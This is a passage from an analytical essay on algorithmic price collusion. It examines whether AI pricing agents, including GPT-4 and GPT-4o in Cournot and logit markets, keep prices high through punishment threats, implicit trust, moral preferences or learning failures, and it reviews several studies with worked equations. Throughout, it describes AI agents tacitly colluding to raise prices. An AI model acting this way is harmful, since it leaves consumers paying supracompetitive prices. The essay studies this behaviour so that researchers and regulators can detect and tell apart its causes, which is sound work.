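His own two-price example shows that observing a punishment isn't enough to establish that it deters cheating. Each firm earns 4 if both price high and 2 if both price low, and a firm that undercuts alone earns 6. After an undercut, both price low for one period and then return to the high price. The cheat gains 2 at once and loses 2 a period later, so cheating pays at any discount factor below 1. Two periods of low prices would deter cheating at discount factors above about 0.62. Harrington reports that in Calvano and colleagues' simulations of a two-price market, Q-learning agents colluded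 by the one-period rule in 43 per cent of periods. An investigator would need to measure how much a punishment costs the deviator as well as whether it occurs.

Keppo and colleagues would rather look at outcomes. They argue that high prices harm consumers whatever process produces them, and that measuring prices is the only feasible diagnostic for now because language models are opaque. That seems too pessimistic, since an experimenter can force a deviation and record the response without understanding the model. But the point about harm is a serious objection to Harrington's proposal. His ban might not cover agents that held back out of implicit trust, because the threat of retaliation would not be what stopped them from deviating. It might also not cover Tran and Yu's pair that ignored forced price cuts.

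## The case for implicit trust

Deshpande and Jacobson mention implicit trust only twice, and the second time they suggest that it "discourages best-response strategies", but it isn't obvious why it would. In the worked duopoly, when both firms produce 25 units, either can raise its profit from 32.5 to 36.8 by deviating. A firm that cares only about its own profit should therefore deviate if it is sure that its rival will produce 25 units whatever happens, and greater certainty only makes deviating safer.

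So trust can keep output low only if an agent also has a reason not to exploit a rival it trusts. The agent may prefer to treat a rival as the rival treats it. It may decide based on what the two firms should do together rather than what it should do alone. Or it may expect a rival that resembles it to make the same choice it does.

### Reciprocity

A reciprocating agent wants to answer restraint with restraint, even if exploiting the rival would pay better. Economists model this in several ways, and one of the simplest is to suppose that an agent dislikes unequal earnings. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fit a utility function to language models' choices that includes these terms:

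$$u=\pi_{\text{own}}-\alpha\max(0,\,\pi_{\text{other}}-\pi_{\text{own}})-\beta\max(0,\,\pi_{\text{own}}-\pi_{\text{other}})$$

Here α measures envy, the dislike of earning less than the other player, and β measures guilt, the dislike of earning more.

Guilt alone can turn restraint into the best answer to restraint. Suppose both firms in the duopoly produce 25 units. If one of them expands slightly, it gains 0.5 per extra unit and its rival loses 1, so the gap between them grows by 1.5. Expanding is worth it only if 0.5 exceeds 1.5β, which means that a firm with β of at least 1/3 stays at 25. More generally, two firms can hold a shared output of *r* units (up to 50) if

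$$\beta\;\ge\;\frac{50-r}{100-r}$$

The Nash output of 50 remains an equilibrium, since a firm whose rival produces 50 can't raise its profit by changing its output. Each firm now does best to match the output it expects from the other, so the same two guilty firms will either show restraint or compete, depending on which they expect from each other.

Some language models behave this way in games that end too soon for retaliation. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o play a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player cooperates or defects and the other responds after seeing that choice. The second player always earns more by defecting, and the game ends after its move. As second player, GPT-4o said it would cooperate in 98 per cent of cases if the first player had cooperated, and in 2 per cent if the first player had defected. The figures for 112 people in an earlier study were 31 and 6 per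 cent. In the harshest version, defecting would have doubled GPT-4o's payoff from 45 to 90, and it still cooperated 90 per cent of the time. When a prompt described it as purely self-interested, GPT-4o cooperated less when it moved first but still returned cooperation almost every time.

Lu and colleagues fitted their utility function to these choices and to those from two related games, and estimated a β of 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. Taken literally, the human β could sustain outputs down to about 34 units in the duopoly, and GPT-4o's could sustain any degree of restraint. But they warn against reading the numbers this way, because the function only summarises behaviour. GPT-4o hardly changed its choices when the payoffs changed, and it may have followed a rule to cooperate whenever possible.

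The pattern also varies with the instructions and the model. Under the original instructions written for human subjects, GPT-4o cooperated after defection 95 per cent of the time, which is near-unconditional cooperation rather than reciprocity. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the dilemma. None of this is direct evidence about GPT-4, the model in the Cournot experiment.

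Reciprocity also does not easily explain how restraint begins. Deshpande and Jacobson told each agent in its prompt that it had last produced the Nash output. A firm that only matches its rival would have stayed at that output, so for restraint to begin, some firm has to cut output before it has any restraint to match.

### Team reasoning and virtual bargaining

Team reasoning could supply the first move. In the economist Michael Bacharach's account, developed in a 1999 paper and a later book, players who identify with a group ask "what should we do?", work out the best combination of actions for the group, and each do their part. Robert Sugden, another economist who developed the idea, stressed that players have reason to do their part only if they are confident that the others are reasoning the same way. That confidence is a form of trust, and players who reason this way don't ask whether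 they would gain by deviating.

With the linear demand curve, two team reasoners would each produce 30 units, half the monopoly output. In the Cournot study's market, no positive output maximizes joint profit, which keeps rising as output falls towards zero. Full team reasoning would therefore predict far more restraint than GPT-4 showed, although agents that didn't know the demand curve might have stopped cutting output at any point.

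In *Collusion in Bertrand vs. Cournot Competition*, Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater (2018) propose a theory they call virtual bargaining. Players work out what they would agree to if they could talk, then act on that agreement without talking. Because nothing enforces the agreement, each player judges it by its worst payoff, which is the lower of what the player earns if the other keeps to the agreement and what it earns if the other switches to its own most profitable response. An agreement is feasible if neither player could raise its own worst payoff by changing its part. The players choose among the feasible agreements by a standard bargaining formula.

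Their simplest illustration is the Traveler's Dilemma. Two players each name a sum from $1 to $100. Both receive the lower sum, and then $2 passes from whoever named more to whoever named less. Each player wants to undercut the other by a dollar, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name $1. But if they tacitly agree on $100, a player who breaks the agreement gains most by naming $99, which still leaves the other with $97. Virtual bargainers therefore name $100.

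Price competition is similar, since undercutting hurts the victim but doesn't ruin it. Melkonyan and colleagues prove that with linear demand, virtual bargainers set a price strictly between the Nash price and the joint-monopoly price. Applying their method to the standard logit market gives a price of about 1.64, a little over a third of the way from Nash to monopoly. Each seller earns about 0.285 if both keep that price. If one switches to its best response, the other still earns 0.237, more than the 0.223 it would earn at the Nash price. The theory involves no punishment and requires only a single period.

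When firms choose output instead, the same reasoning predicts the Nash equilibrium. Melkonyan and colleagues prove this for linear demand, where a rival that best-responds to a cut in output expands its own and takes the benefit. It also holds in the Cournot study's market, where a firm that produces *q* earns √(50*q*) − 0.5*q* − 5 if its rival best-responds. That profit is 17.9 at 25 units and 19.7 at 40, and it peaks at 20 at the Nash output of 50. Any agreement to produce less than the Nash output therefore gives a firm a lower worst-case payoff than it could get by producing more.

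The theory does fit the evidence on people. In *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot*, Suetens and Potters (2025) argue from past laboratory experiments that tacit collusion is often significantly greater when subjects choose prices than when they choose quantities. But the theory can't explain why GPT-4 restricted its output. Deshpande and Jacobson don't discuss this implication, and cite Melkonyan and colleagues only for the point that best responses lead to competitive outcomes.

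Virtual bargaining also does not fully explain why players refrain from undercutting, since a player who expects the other to keep a price of 1.64 could still gain by charging less. Melkonyan and colleagues assume that each player is certain of keeping the bargain but allows that the other may not, and they concede that these beliefs are somewhat inconsistent. To explain why people keep such bargains, they cite experiments in which subjects dislike violating unspoken agreements. Whether a language model has a similar aversion would need to be tested.

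### Reasoning from similarity

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s for a standard he called superrationality. If two players are equally rational and face the same problem, they will reach the same conclusion, so each can disregard the outcomes in which they choose differently. Both are better off if they both cooperate than if they both defect, so they cooperate, even if they meet only once.

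People rarely have good grounds for assuming such a close resemblance, but two agents that run the same model on the same prompt have much better grounds. If an argument for expanding output persuades one agent, it will probably persuade its copy too, so the agent should compare producing 25 units each with producing 50 each, not with expanding alone. The resemblance isn't perfect, because the agents write their own notes and a model's answers usually vary randomly between calls. A more basic difficulty is that Deshpande and Jacobson never told the agents what kind of rival they faced. GPT-4 would have had to guess that it was playing a copy or infer it from the market record.

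Even if the agent knew, philosophers would still disagree about whether it should cooperate. Many decision theorists hold that an agent should consider only what its choice causes. Its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, so on their view each agent should deviate whatever its copy is likely to do. Others think a reliable correlation between the two choices is reason enough to cooperate. The dispute goes back to a thought experiment called Newcomb's problem. Market experiments won't settle it, though they could show which way a particular model reasons.

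### A formal model of moral restraint

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a model in 2013 that covers the ground between selfishness and full superrationality. They call its agent *homo moralis*. The agent gives weight 1 − *k* to its own payoff as things stand and weight *k* to the payoff it would get if its rival acted as it does:

$$u(q,r)=(1-k)\,\pi(q,r)+k\,\pi(q,q)$$

At *k* = 0 the agent is purely selfish. At *k* = 1 it follows a version of Kant's rule and does only what it would want everyone to do.

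In the duopoly, the profit formula 100*q*/(*q* + *r*) − 0.5*q* − 5 simplifies to 45 − 0.5*q* if both firms produce *q*. The moral agent's utility is greatest where a small change in *q* makes no difference:

$$(1-k)\left[\frac{100\,r}{(q+r)^2}-0.5\right]-0.5\,k=0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
(1-k)\,\frac{100\,r}{(q+r)^2}=0.5$$

Two agents with the same *k* produce the same amount, so we can set *r* = *q*. The fraction becomes 25/*q*, and

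$$q=50\,(1-k)$$

The price is then 1/(1 − *k*).

| *k* | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 1.11 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 2.00 | 32.5 |

Each agent will therefore halve its output only if it gives equal weight to what it earns and what it would earn if its rival made the same choice. The average prices in the nine GPT-4 runs, from 1.10 to a little over 1.80, correspond to a *k* between about 0.09 and 0.45. When Lu and colleagues included this moral weight in their fitted function, they estimated *k* at 0.10 for people and 0.05 for GPT-4o. They interpret GPT-4o's cooperation as having little to do with universal rules.

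The same formula can describe an agent that isn't moral. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) presents *k* as the probability, in a hypothetical scenario, that each other player switches to one's own strategy. An agent that believed this about its rival would behave exactly like *homo moralis*. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) notes that Kantian concern has a mathematical effect similar to that of the false belief that one's action influences the opponent's, which psychologists call magical thinking. If the two agents are copies of one model, however, the belief that their choices are correlated may be true.

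Reading *k* as a fixed moral weight fits the Cournot study badly. If a rival produces 50 units, an agent with *k* = 1/2 does best by its own objective to produce about 21, letting the rival take most of the market indefinitely. GPT-4 instead settled on the Nash output against the opponent that always produced it. This result makes more sense if *k* is a belief about the rival, because an agent should stop expecting its rival to follow when it sees that the rival's output stays the same whatever the agent does.

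Alger and Weibull also studied where a moral weight might come from. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) reports their proof that evolution leads to a *k* equal to the degree to which similar types are matched with each other. Under random matching, this is zero and only selfishness survives. If firms kept whichever model earned the most, and each model competed only with copies of itself, selection would favour a high *k*. But nobody selected GPT-4 that way, so if it has such a disposition, it more likely comes from its training text or its later training as an assistant.

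### Training agents to be selfish or moral

Lu and colleagues tried to instil these preferences directly by fine-tuning GPT-4o to create a "rational" agent with *k* = 0 and a "moral" agent with *k* = 1/2. They trained each agent on 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. For each dilemma, they computed the choice that maximised the agent's utility, assuming that opponents cooperate as often as the human subjects did, and trained the model on both the reasoning and the answer. In most of the examples, the target preference called for a different choice from the one that altruism or a dislike of inequality would.

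The training changed how the agents played the dilemma. The rational agent never returned cooperation when it moved second, while the moral agent did so 89 per cent of the time. Lu and colleagues then paired the agents in the standard logit market, using the two prompts from Fish and colleagues' experiment, one stressing long-run profit and the other pointing out that undercutting increases sales. Here are the average prices over the last 20 of 300 rounds:

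| Pair | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two unmodified GPT-4o agents | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Two rational agents | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Two moral agents | 1.639 | 1.436 |
| Rational agent facing a moral one | 1.656 | 1.483 |
| Moral agent facing a rational one | 1.683 | 1.490 |

The moral model predicts that two sellers with *k* = 1/2 will charge about 1.71 even if they meet only once, while two selfish sellers will charge 1.47. The moral agents instead charged less than the rational ones under both prompts, and with the undercutting prompt they priced below the Nash level of 1.473.

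Lu and colleagues consider the low prices consistent with Kantian preferences, which favour outcomes that everyone could adopt. But the universalised payoff in their formula is the seller's own profit and doesn't include customers, so a seller who asks "what if we both did this?" should favour higher prices. GPT-4o may have learned a broader idea of moral conduct from the training that includes fairness to customers. The 400 one-shot dilemmas may also have taught it little about the formula that could carry over to pricing. With only three runs for each pair of like agents, the smaller differences may be noise.

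The experiment does support one premise of the trust explanation, that agents can bring dispositions into a market from elsewhere. Training changed the agents' prices even though the training data contained nothing about prices. The experiment also shows that a readiness to return cooperation isn't necessary for high prices. The rational agents, which had always exploited a cooperative first mover in the dilemma, still priced more than halfway to monopoly under the profit prompt. According to Lu and colleagues, these agents tended to avoid aggressive price-cutting, which helped to preserve long-run profit. That seems more like foresight than trust, though the agents weren't wholly selfish, since they repaid an investor about half the time in a separate trust game.

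### Is trust a threat under another name?

A sceptic will object that this kind of trust ends as soon as the rival betrays it, and that the prospect of losing it deters the rival from doing so. If so, implicit trust is itself a punishment threat.

For reciprocity, the objection is largely right about the effect on the rival. A firm with β = 1/3 and no envy that expects its rival to repeat last period's output will produce 25 units as long as the rival does. If the rival jumps to 45.7, the firm no longer has an advantage to feel guilty about, and it does best to expand to 45.7 as well. If the rival returns to 25, so does the firm. This is tit-for-tat, and it would deter any selfish rival with a discount factor above about 0.29, even though the firm does not intend to punish. An investigator who applied Harrington's definition of collusion to these responses would probably find a scheme of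 reward and punishment.

The two explanations still differ about what restrains a firm. A firm that holds back out of fear will deviate as soon as it learns that its rival won't react, while one that holds back out of guilt will continue to do so, because its restraint never depended on the rival's reaction. Both motives can operate in the same market, with one firm restrained by guilt and its selfish rival by the prospect that its deviation will be matched. Asking whether "the agents" rely on threat or trust can hide the fact that their motives differ.

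They can also differ in how far a response goes. When the guilty firm expands to 45.7, its profit rises from 17.9 to about 22, so it sacrifices nothing. Flooding the market with 80 units, as in the carrot-and-stick strategy, costs the punisher money in that period. In the fitted function, envy is the term that would make an agent pay to bring down a rival that had pulled ahead. Lu and colleagues estimated it at only 0.04 for GPT-4o, against 0.16 for people. Such an agent might be very reluctant to exploit others yet have little desire for costly revenge.

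The objection fails for an agent with a fixed moral weight. If its rival raises output from 25 units to 45.7, an agent with *k* = 1/2 cuts its own output to about 22, which makes the deviation even more profitable. Such an agent makes no threat of punishment, and a selfish rival could exploit it forever.

A trusting agent expects its rival to hold back. If it expects this because the rival would fear losing its cooperation, the trust rests on a threat. Trust is a separate explanation only if the expectation has some other basis. Similarity can provide one, since an agent that would not exploit a restrained rival has some reason to think that a copy of itself wouldn't either. In the best version of the trust explanation, therefore, an agent expects restraint because its rival is similar to it, and holds back to reciprocate. This fits the two-firm experiment, where GPT-4 held back against itself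 but competed against opponents that showed no restraint.

The difference in motive affects conduct when retaliation is impossible, as in a period that both firms know is the last, or a one-time meeting between agents. An agent restrained only by fear has no reason to hold back there, while one restrained by guilt or a moral weight has the same reason as before. GPT-4o's choices as second mover are evidence of this kind, because it passed up the larger payoff even though its own move ended the game. But that game had only two options and stated the payoffs explicitly, and an agent told to maximise profit in a market may behave quite differently.

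## The case that neither is needed

The threat and trust explanations both assume that an agent has learned that cutting its price would raise its profit this period, but holds back anyway. If the agent never learns this, the price can stay high without any threat of punishment or trust between agents.

To discover this, an agent has to measure how much a price cut earns while its rival's price stays the same. Several common learning methods measure that badly or not at all.

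### Price cuts that nobody tries

A Q-learner updates the estimated value of a price in its table only when it charges that price. Suppose two sellers in the standard market have stopped exploring, both charge 1.925, and neither would react to a cut. Keeping the price is worth 0.337/0.05 = 6.74 to each. Cutting to 1.66 for one period and then returning is worth 0.412 + 0.95 × 6.74, or about 6.81, so the cut is more profitable. But if a seller's estimate for 1.66 is 5, or still the zero it started with, the seller will never charge 1.66 and so will never correct the estimate.

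Tran and Yu's first pair of agents, which priced high although neither would have responded to a price cut by the other, were close to what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined in 1993, the players' beliefs are right about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently.

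Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that Q-learners can lock themselves into a high price this way. Their sellers remember last period's prices. Until a deadline they choose at random, favouring prices with higher values in the table, and from then on they always choose the price with the highest value. Let *p*ᶜ be a price that earns every seller more than the Nash price does. All the sellers charge *p*ᶜ forever after the deadline if each seller's table meets two conditions at that point:

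- **Ranking:** *p*ᶜ has the highest value of any price, both in the sellers' current situation and in the situation where everyone has just charged *p*ᶜ.
- **Level:** where everyone has just charged *p*ᶜ, no other price has a value above π(*p*ᶜ)/(1 − δ), which is what charging *p*ᶜ forever is worth.

The ranking condition makes the sellers choose *p*ᶜ at the deadline and again in the next period. From then on, each seller revises only its cell for *p*ᶜ, which moves towards π(*p*ᶜ)/(1 − δ), or 6.74 in the example. The level condition ensures that this cell never falls below the value of any other price. Neither condition requires the table's values for price cuts to be accurate.

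The sellers can reach this state from a table of zeros. Suppose they all charge *p*ᶜ in every period before the deadline. The value of *p*ᶜ grows while the values of all other prices stay at zero, so the sellers become ever more likely to choose it again. Chica and colleagues calculate the probability of this path and use it as a lower bound on the probability of lock-in. With two sellers and 15 prices, both sellers choose at random in the first two periods, so the bound can't exceed 1 in 15⁴, or about 1 in 50,000. The bound proves that lock-in is possible but doesn't show that it is common. The same argument works for the Nash price, as long as that price earns a profit, so chance early on can decide whether the market ends up competitive.

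More exploration lowers the bound, and Calvano and colleagues' agents explored for hundreds of thousands of periods. Chica and colleagues say that agents that have tried price cuts that often assign low values to cutting because they have learned that it is punished, not out of ignorance. That seems right if the values are accurate, which a 2026 audit of such agents has examined.

A table that satisfies both conditions might also prescribe the Nash price after any deviation, which is grim trigger. Or it might prescribe *p*ᶜ in every situation, which Chica and colleagues call naive collusion. Both tables produce the same prices until an agent deviates, but deviating is profitable under naive collusion.

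Agents can learn about a price without charging it if they can work out what it would have earned. Chica and colleagues point to simulations by the economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, in which algorithms that learned only from the prices they had charged could sustain prices close to the monopoly level. Prices were competitive when the algorithms also learned from the profits they would have earned at prices they had not charged.

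Something similar can happen in financial markets. Fortune describes a study, co-written by the Wharton finance professor Itay Goldstein, in which trading bots permanently gave up a risky strategy after it led to a loss. They traded cautiously even when aggressive trades would have been more profitable, and collectively they benefited. The study's term for this is "artificial stupidity".

### Estimates that move together

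Prices can also stay high among agents that never stop experimenting. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies simple Q-learners that keep one estimate for each price and don't remember what their rival charged, so they can't learn a strategy like tit-for-tat. They usually choose the price with the higher estimate and occasionally pick at random.

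Suppose each of two sellers can charge a high or a low price. Both earn 3 if both price high and 2 if both price low. If only one prices low, it earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. The low price is therefore worth 0.5 more whatever the rival does. Let each agent ignore the future and move its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new profit. After a long spell of high prices, A's occasional experiments have just pushed its estimate for the low price above 3:

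| Period | A's estimates (high, low) | B's estimates (high, low) | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00, 3.02 | 3.00, 2.90 | A low, B high |
| 2 | 3.00, 3.07 | 2.85, 2.90 | Both low |
| 3 | 3.00, 2.96 | 2.85, 2.81 | Both high |

In period 1, A undercuts and B earns only 1.5, so B's estimate for the high price falls and B switches to the low one. B is reacting only to its own poor profit, although the switch looks like retaliation. In period 2, both earn 2 and their estimates for the low price fall. Their estimates for the high price still largely reflect the time when both charged it, so both go back to it.

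Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents experiment independently, but each one's profit depends on both prices, so their estimates are wrong in the same way at the same time. The agents therefore fall into a cycle in which they price high most of the time. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) summarises this finding as holding for moderate rates of experimentation. Coupling disappears if the agents update the estimates for all prices at the same speed, because they then no longer return to the high price on the basis of an outdated estimate.

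Agents can also be too closely synchronised to learn about undercutting. Two copies of a program with no randomness will try the same prices at the same time, so neither ever tests what happens when it alone charges less. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) finds that such pairs always end up with seemingly collusive prices, while a broad class of programs that keep choosing partly at random never do in the long run.

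Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, suggest this is a narrow risk. They tested a range of simple learning algorithms in several price-competition markets and found lasting high prices only when a few sellers all ran the same version of certain algorithms. When sellers ran different algorithms, prices quickly converged to the Nash level. Agents that usually chose the price they estimated to be best, and sometimes a random one, also reached the Nash price, so coupling probably depends on details such as how fast the estimates change.

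### Trial and error

A firm can make this kind of mistake without a table of estimates, for example if it repeats any change in output that raised its profit and reverses any that lowered it. The economists Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler studied such a rule in Cournot competition.

Take the linear market, where the price is 120 minus total output and the Nash output is 40 units each. Both firms start there and change their output by 2 units every period. Firm A happens to begin with a cut and firm B with an increase:

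| Period | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 38 | 42 | 40 | 1,520 | 1,680 |
| 3 | 40 | 44 | 36 | 1,440 | 1,584 |
| 4 | 38 | 42 | 40 | 1,520 | 1,680 |
| 5 | 36 | 40 | 44 | 1,584 | 1,760 |
| 6 | 34 | 38 | 48 | 1,632 | 1,824 |

In period 2, A's profit falls and B's rises, so A reverses its cut while B repeats its increase. Both expand in period 3, both earn less, and both reverse. From period 4 on they cut output together, and each cut raises both profits. Each firm behaves as if its own cut had raised its profit, when its rival's cut did. If the firms took turns and each judged its own change before the other moved, they would stay close to 40 units.

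This rule would account for much of what Deshpande and Jacobson observed, without threats or trust. Against a rival that always produces the Nash output, a firm following the rule measures the effect of its own changes and stays near that output. It also stays near the Nash output against a best-response player, which in Deshpande and Jacobson's market barely changes its output when its rival makes small changes around that level. Two firms gradually restrain their output only if both follow the rule. These predictions match GPT-4's behaviour against all three opponents.

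The rule doesn't perfectly match GPT-4's behaviour. The market GPT-4 competed in has no finite monopoly output, so the rule gives firms no reason to stop cutting output, but GPT-4's output fell only to about half the Nash level. Nobody has shown that GPT-4 adjusted its output this way. Still, the human subjects in *From Imitation to Collusion* gradually cut their output in a similar way.

### High prices from sellers that learn well

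All the agents discussed so far misjudge what a price cut would earn. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that high prices can also arise when neither seller makes this mistake.

Their result concerns no-regret algorithms. A seller's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout, given the prices its rival actually charged. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines the average regret after *n* rounds as

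$$R_n=\max_{p}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\pi_t(p)-\pi_t(p_t)\big]$$

where $\pi_t(p)$ is the profit that price *p* would have earned in round *t*, and $p_t$ is the price that the seller charged. An algorithm has no regret if this average falls to zero over time, whatever the rival does. One such algorithm picks prices at random but favours those that would have earned more so far. It evaluates every price in every round, so it can't overlook a profitable cut for long.

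In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' main setting, two sellers have no costs, and the one with the lower price makes the whole sale. Customers will pay up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1, while the Nash price is close to zero. One seller, the learner, commits to a no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimizer, then chooses its own pricing method. If the optimizer earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, the average price stays well above the Nash level and both sellers profit.

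The proof starts with an optimizer that draws its price uniformly between 0 and 1 in every round. If the learner charges *p*, it makes the sale with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. Its average earnings are highest at *p* = 1/2, so a no-regret learner ends up charging about 1/2 nearly all the time. On average, the learner then earns about 1/4 per round, and the optimizer earns about 1/8 by making the sale when it draws a lower price. Together they earn about 3/8, which is also the average price customers pay.

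To earn an average of *c* per round, an optimizer must charge at least *c*/2 in at least a fraction *c*/2 of the rounds. The learner could therefore have charged *c*/2 throughout and earned at least *c*²/8, even if ties halved its sales. Since the learner has no regret, it earns about that much or more, so the optimizer can't earn a high profit while leaving the learner with nothing.

The proof guarantees only small profits, with a lower bound for the optimizer of about 1 per cent of the monopoly profit. The claim that prices come close to monopoly rests on numerical calculations with up to 200 possible prices, in which the optimizer's best fixed strategy led to an average price of about 2/*e*, or 0.74. A calculation with continuous prices shows where this number comes from. Suppose the optimizer's price exceeds any *p* between 1/*e* and 1 with probability 1/(*ep*). The learner then earns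 *p* × 1/(*ep*) = 1/*e* at every such price. If the optimizer charges the top price slightly more often than that, the learner does best just below 1. The optimizer then undercuts it in about 63 per cent of rounds and earns

$$\int_{1/e}^{1}p\cdot\frac{1}{e\,p^2}\,dp=\frac{1}{e}$$

Each seller earns about 0.37, so the average price is about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that this kind of arrangement can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither seller can gain noticeably by switching to a different algorithm. This requires the learner to have no swap regret, a stricter standard under which it also couldn't have gained by replacing every use of one price with another. The optimizer draws its prices from the same distribution in every round regardless of what the learner does, so it can't be threatening the learner.

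It's less clear that the learner poses no threat. When the learner charges 0.98, the optimizer could earn 0.97 in that round by charging 0.97. It doesn't do this every time because the learner would gradually lower its price too. The learner sacrifices nothing and has no rule for retaliating, but its reaction makes constant undercutting unprofitable. The theorem shows that nobody has to program or intend a threat, but it doesn't show that the rival's reaction is irrelevant.

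The result also requires two different kinds of seller. If both use no-swap-regret algorithms, prices become competitive, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove the same for a common class of no-regret algorithms. The result therefore does little to explain the Cournot experiment, in which prices were highest when identical agents competed with each other.

### A shared model that leans towards high prices

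When rival sellers take advice from the same language model, a bias in that model affects both prices at once. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyzes this with two parameters. The propensity θ is the probability that the model is in a "high-price mode", which both sellers share in a given round. The output fidelity ρ, between 0.5 and 1, is the probability that its recommendation to each seller matches that mode. Both sellers follow the recommendations, and the provider periodically retrains the model on their results. Retraining raises θ if high recommendations earned more on average than low ones and lowers it if they earned less.

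In their market, each seller earns 2*r* if both price high and 2 if both price low. If only one prices low, it earns 2 + *r* and the other earns *r*. Setting *r* = 1.5 gives the same profits as in the coupling example. Suppose that θ starts at 0.5:

| Fidelity | Average profit after a high recommendation | Average profit after a low recommendation | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.9 | 2.73 | 2.27 | θ rises |
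| ρ = 0.7 | 2.37 | 2.63 | θ falls |

A low price earns 0.5 more than a high one, whatever the rival charges. At high fidelity, however, a seller told to price high usually faces a rival that received the same advice, so high recommendations appear to work better. The retraining attributes the resulting profit to the seller's own high price, though it comes from the rival also pricing high.

The tipping point is

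$$\rho_c=\frac{1+\sqrt{(2-r)/r}}{2}$$

which is about 0.79 when *r* = 1.5. Below it, retraining drives θ to zero and prices become competitive. Above it, the outcome depends on where θ starts. At ρ = 0.9, a model that starts with θ above about 0.08 ends up at 0.92, and both sellers then price high about three quarters of the time. A model that starts lower ends at zero.

Cao and Hu warn that sellers may raise fidelity unintentionally by setting the model to give the most consistent answers it can. They also find that when θ starts in the range that leads to high prices, infrequent retraining makes that outcome more certain, because large batches of data average out the chance results that might have tipped the model the other way. A revised version, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, adds that anything that loosens the link between the model's leaning and the sellers' prices,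 such as using different providers or overriding some recommendations, favours competition.

Models from different providers may still behave alike, though. The Decoder reports research in which models from separate companies gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, although none of the questions were about prices. The problem also extends beyond language models. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) shows in a theoretical model that consumers are worse off when firms' predictions about them are more closely correlated.

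Cao and Hu's theory is untested. Its feedback loop requires providers to retrain their models on competing sellers' pricing results, which did not happen during the experiments with language-model agents. Only the fixed leaning could apply there, because the model would already have it from earlier training.

### What could apply to language-model agents

Language-model agents don't explore on a schedule, so they may never try a price cut. A model might write in its notes that undercutting risks a price war, keep its price steady for 300 periods and never learn whether the rival would have reacted. If the rival wouldn't have reacted, the outcome is a self-confirming equilibrium.

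Trial and error is also plausible. These agents work from their market record and notes, and could easily credit their own price increase for a profit that came from the rival's increase. Spontaneous coupling in its exact form is less likely, because a language model doesn't keep a separate running estimate for each price. The no-regret theorem doesn't cover language-model agents unless someone shows that they meet the no-regret condition, though a language-model agent could play the optimizer against a no-regret seller.

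A built-in leaning would explain why, in Fish and colleagues' experiment, the prompt that stressed long-run profit sometimes led to prices above the monopoly level. Neither fear of punishment nor trust can account for that, because both sellers would earn more if they lowered their prices together. When Keppo and colleagues told their agents to avoid collusion without explaining how, prices fell below the Nash level, almost to cost. Instructions can evidently lead these models to set prices that make little sense for profit.

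But a leaning toward low output doesn't by itself fit the Cournot study, because GPT-4 didn't restrict output against the fixed Nash player. Any such leaning must have been too weak to keep GPT-4's output low when its rival didn't restrict its own.

### Whether to call it collusion

Calvano and colleagues would exclude most of these cases, since their definition is meant to rule out high prices that result from a failure to optimise. In later work they distinguish genuine collusion, which depends on reward and punishment, from spurious collusion, in which the algorithms fail to find a profitable price cut. Chica and colleagues accept that lock-in from an empty table is spurious in this sense.

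The distinction matters in practice because a seller whose software overlooks a profitable price cut can gain by replacing it, so competition should eventually correct the mistake. With genuine collusion, there is no mistake to correct. However, a seller that earns 0.337 instead of 0.223 has little cause to suspect a fault in its software. And if better software leads both sellers back to the Nash price, the upgrade will bring only a brief gain. A seller that foresaw this might keep the poor software on purpose. It would then be holding back because it expected its rival to react.

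Bichler and colleagues, like Fish and colleagues, define collusion by its results. A regulator who looked only for punishment would miss lock-in and coupling, and banning retaliation would not lower the prices they produce. Requiring algorithms to explore more, or to evaluate prices they haven't charged, might lower them.

The no-regret theorem fits neither of Calvano and colleagues' categories. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that both sellers succeed in optimizing and neither uses a threat, so the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to expand. Hartline disagrees. He told Quanta Magazine that collusion is "a two-way thing" and that a single seller must be able to choose not to collude. In his view, a seller with a no-swap-regret algorithm has made that choice, whatever its rival does. He would ban all other pricing algorithms, including the optimizer's fixed strategy. Aaron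 Roth, one of Arunachaleswaran's co-authors, points out that a seller can have regret just by being "kind of dumb", which has never been illegal.

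## What each explanation predicts

An agent that expects punishment for deviating, an agent that trusts its rival, and an agent that has never tried to deviate can all charge the same price for 300 periods. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something in the market that should affect the three differently. Experimenters usually force one agent to deviate, but this distinguishes the three less well than it seems to.

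### Why the obvious test misleads

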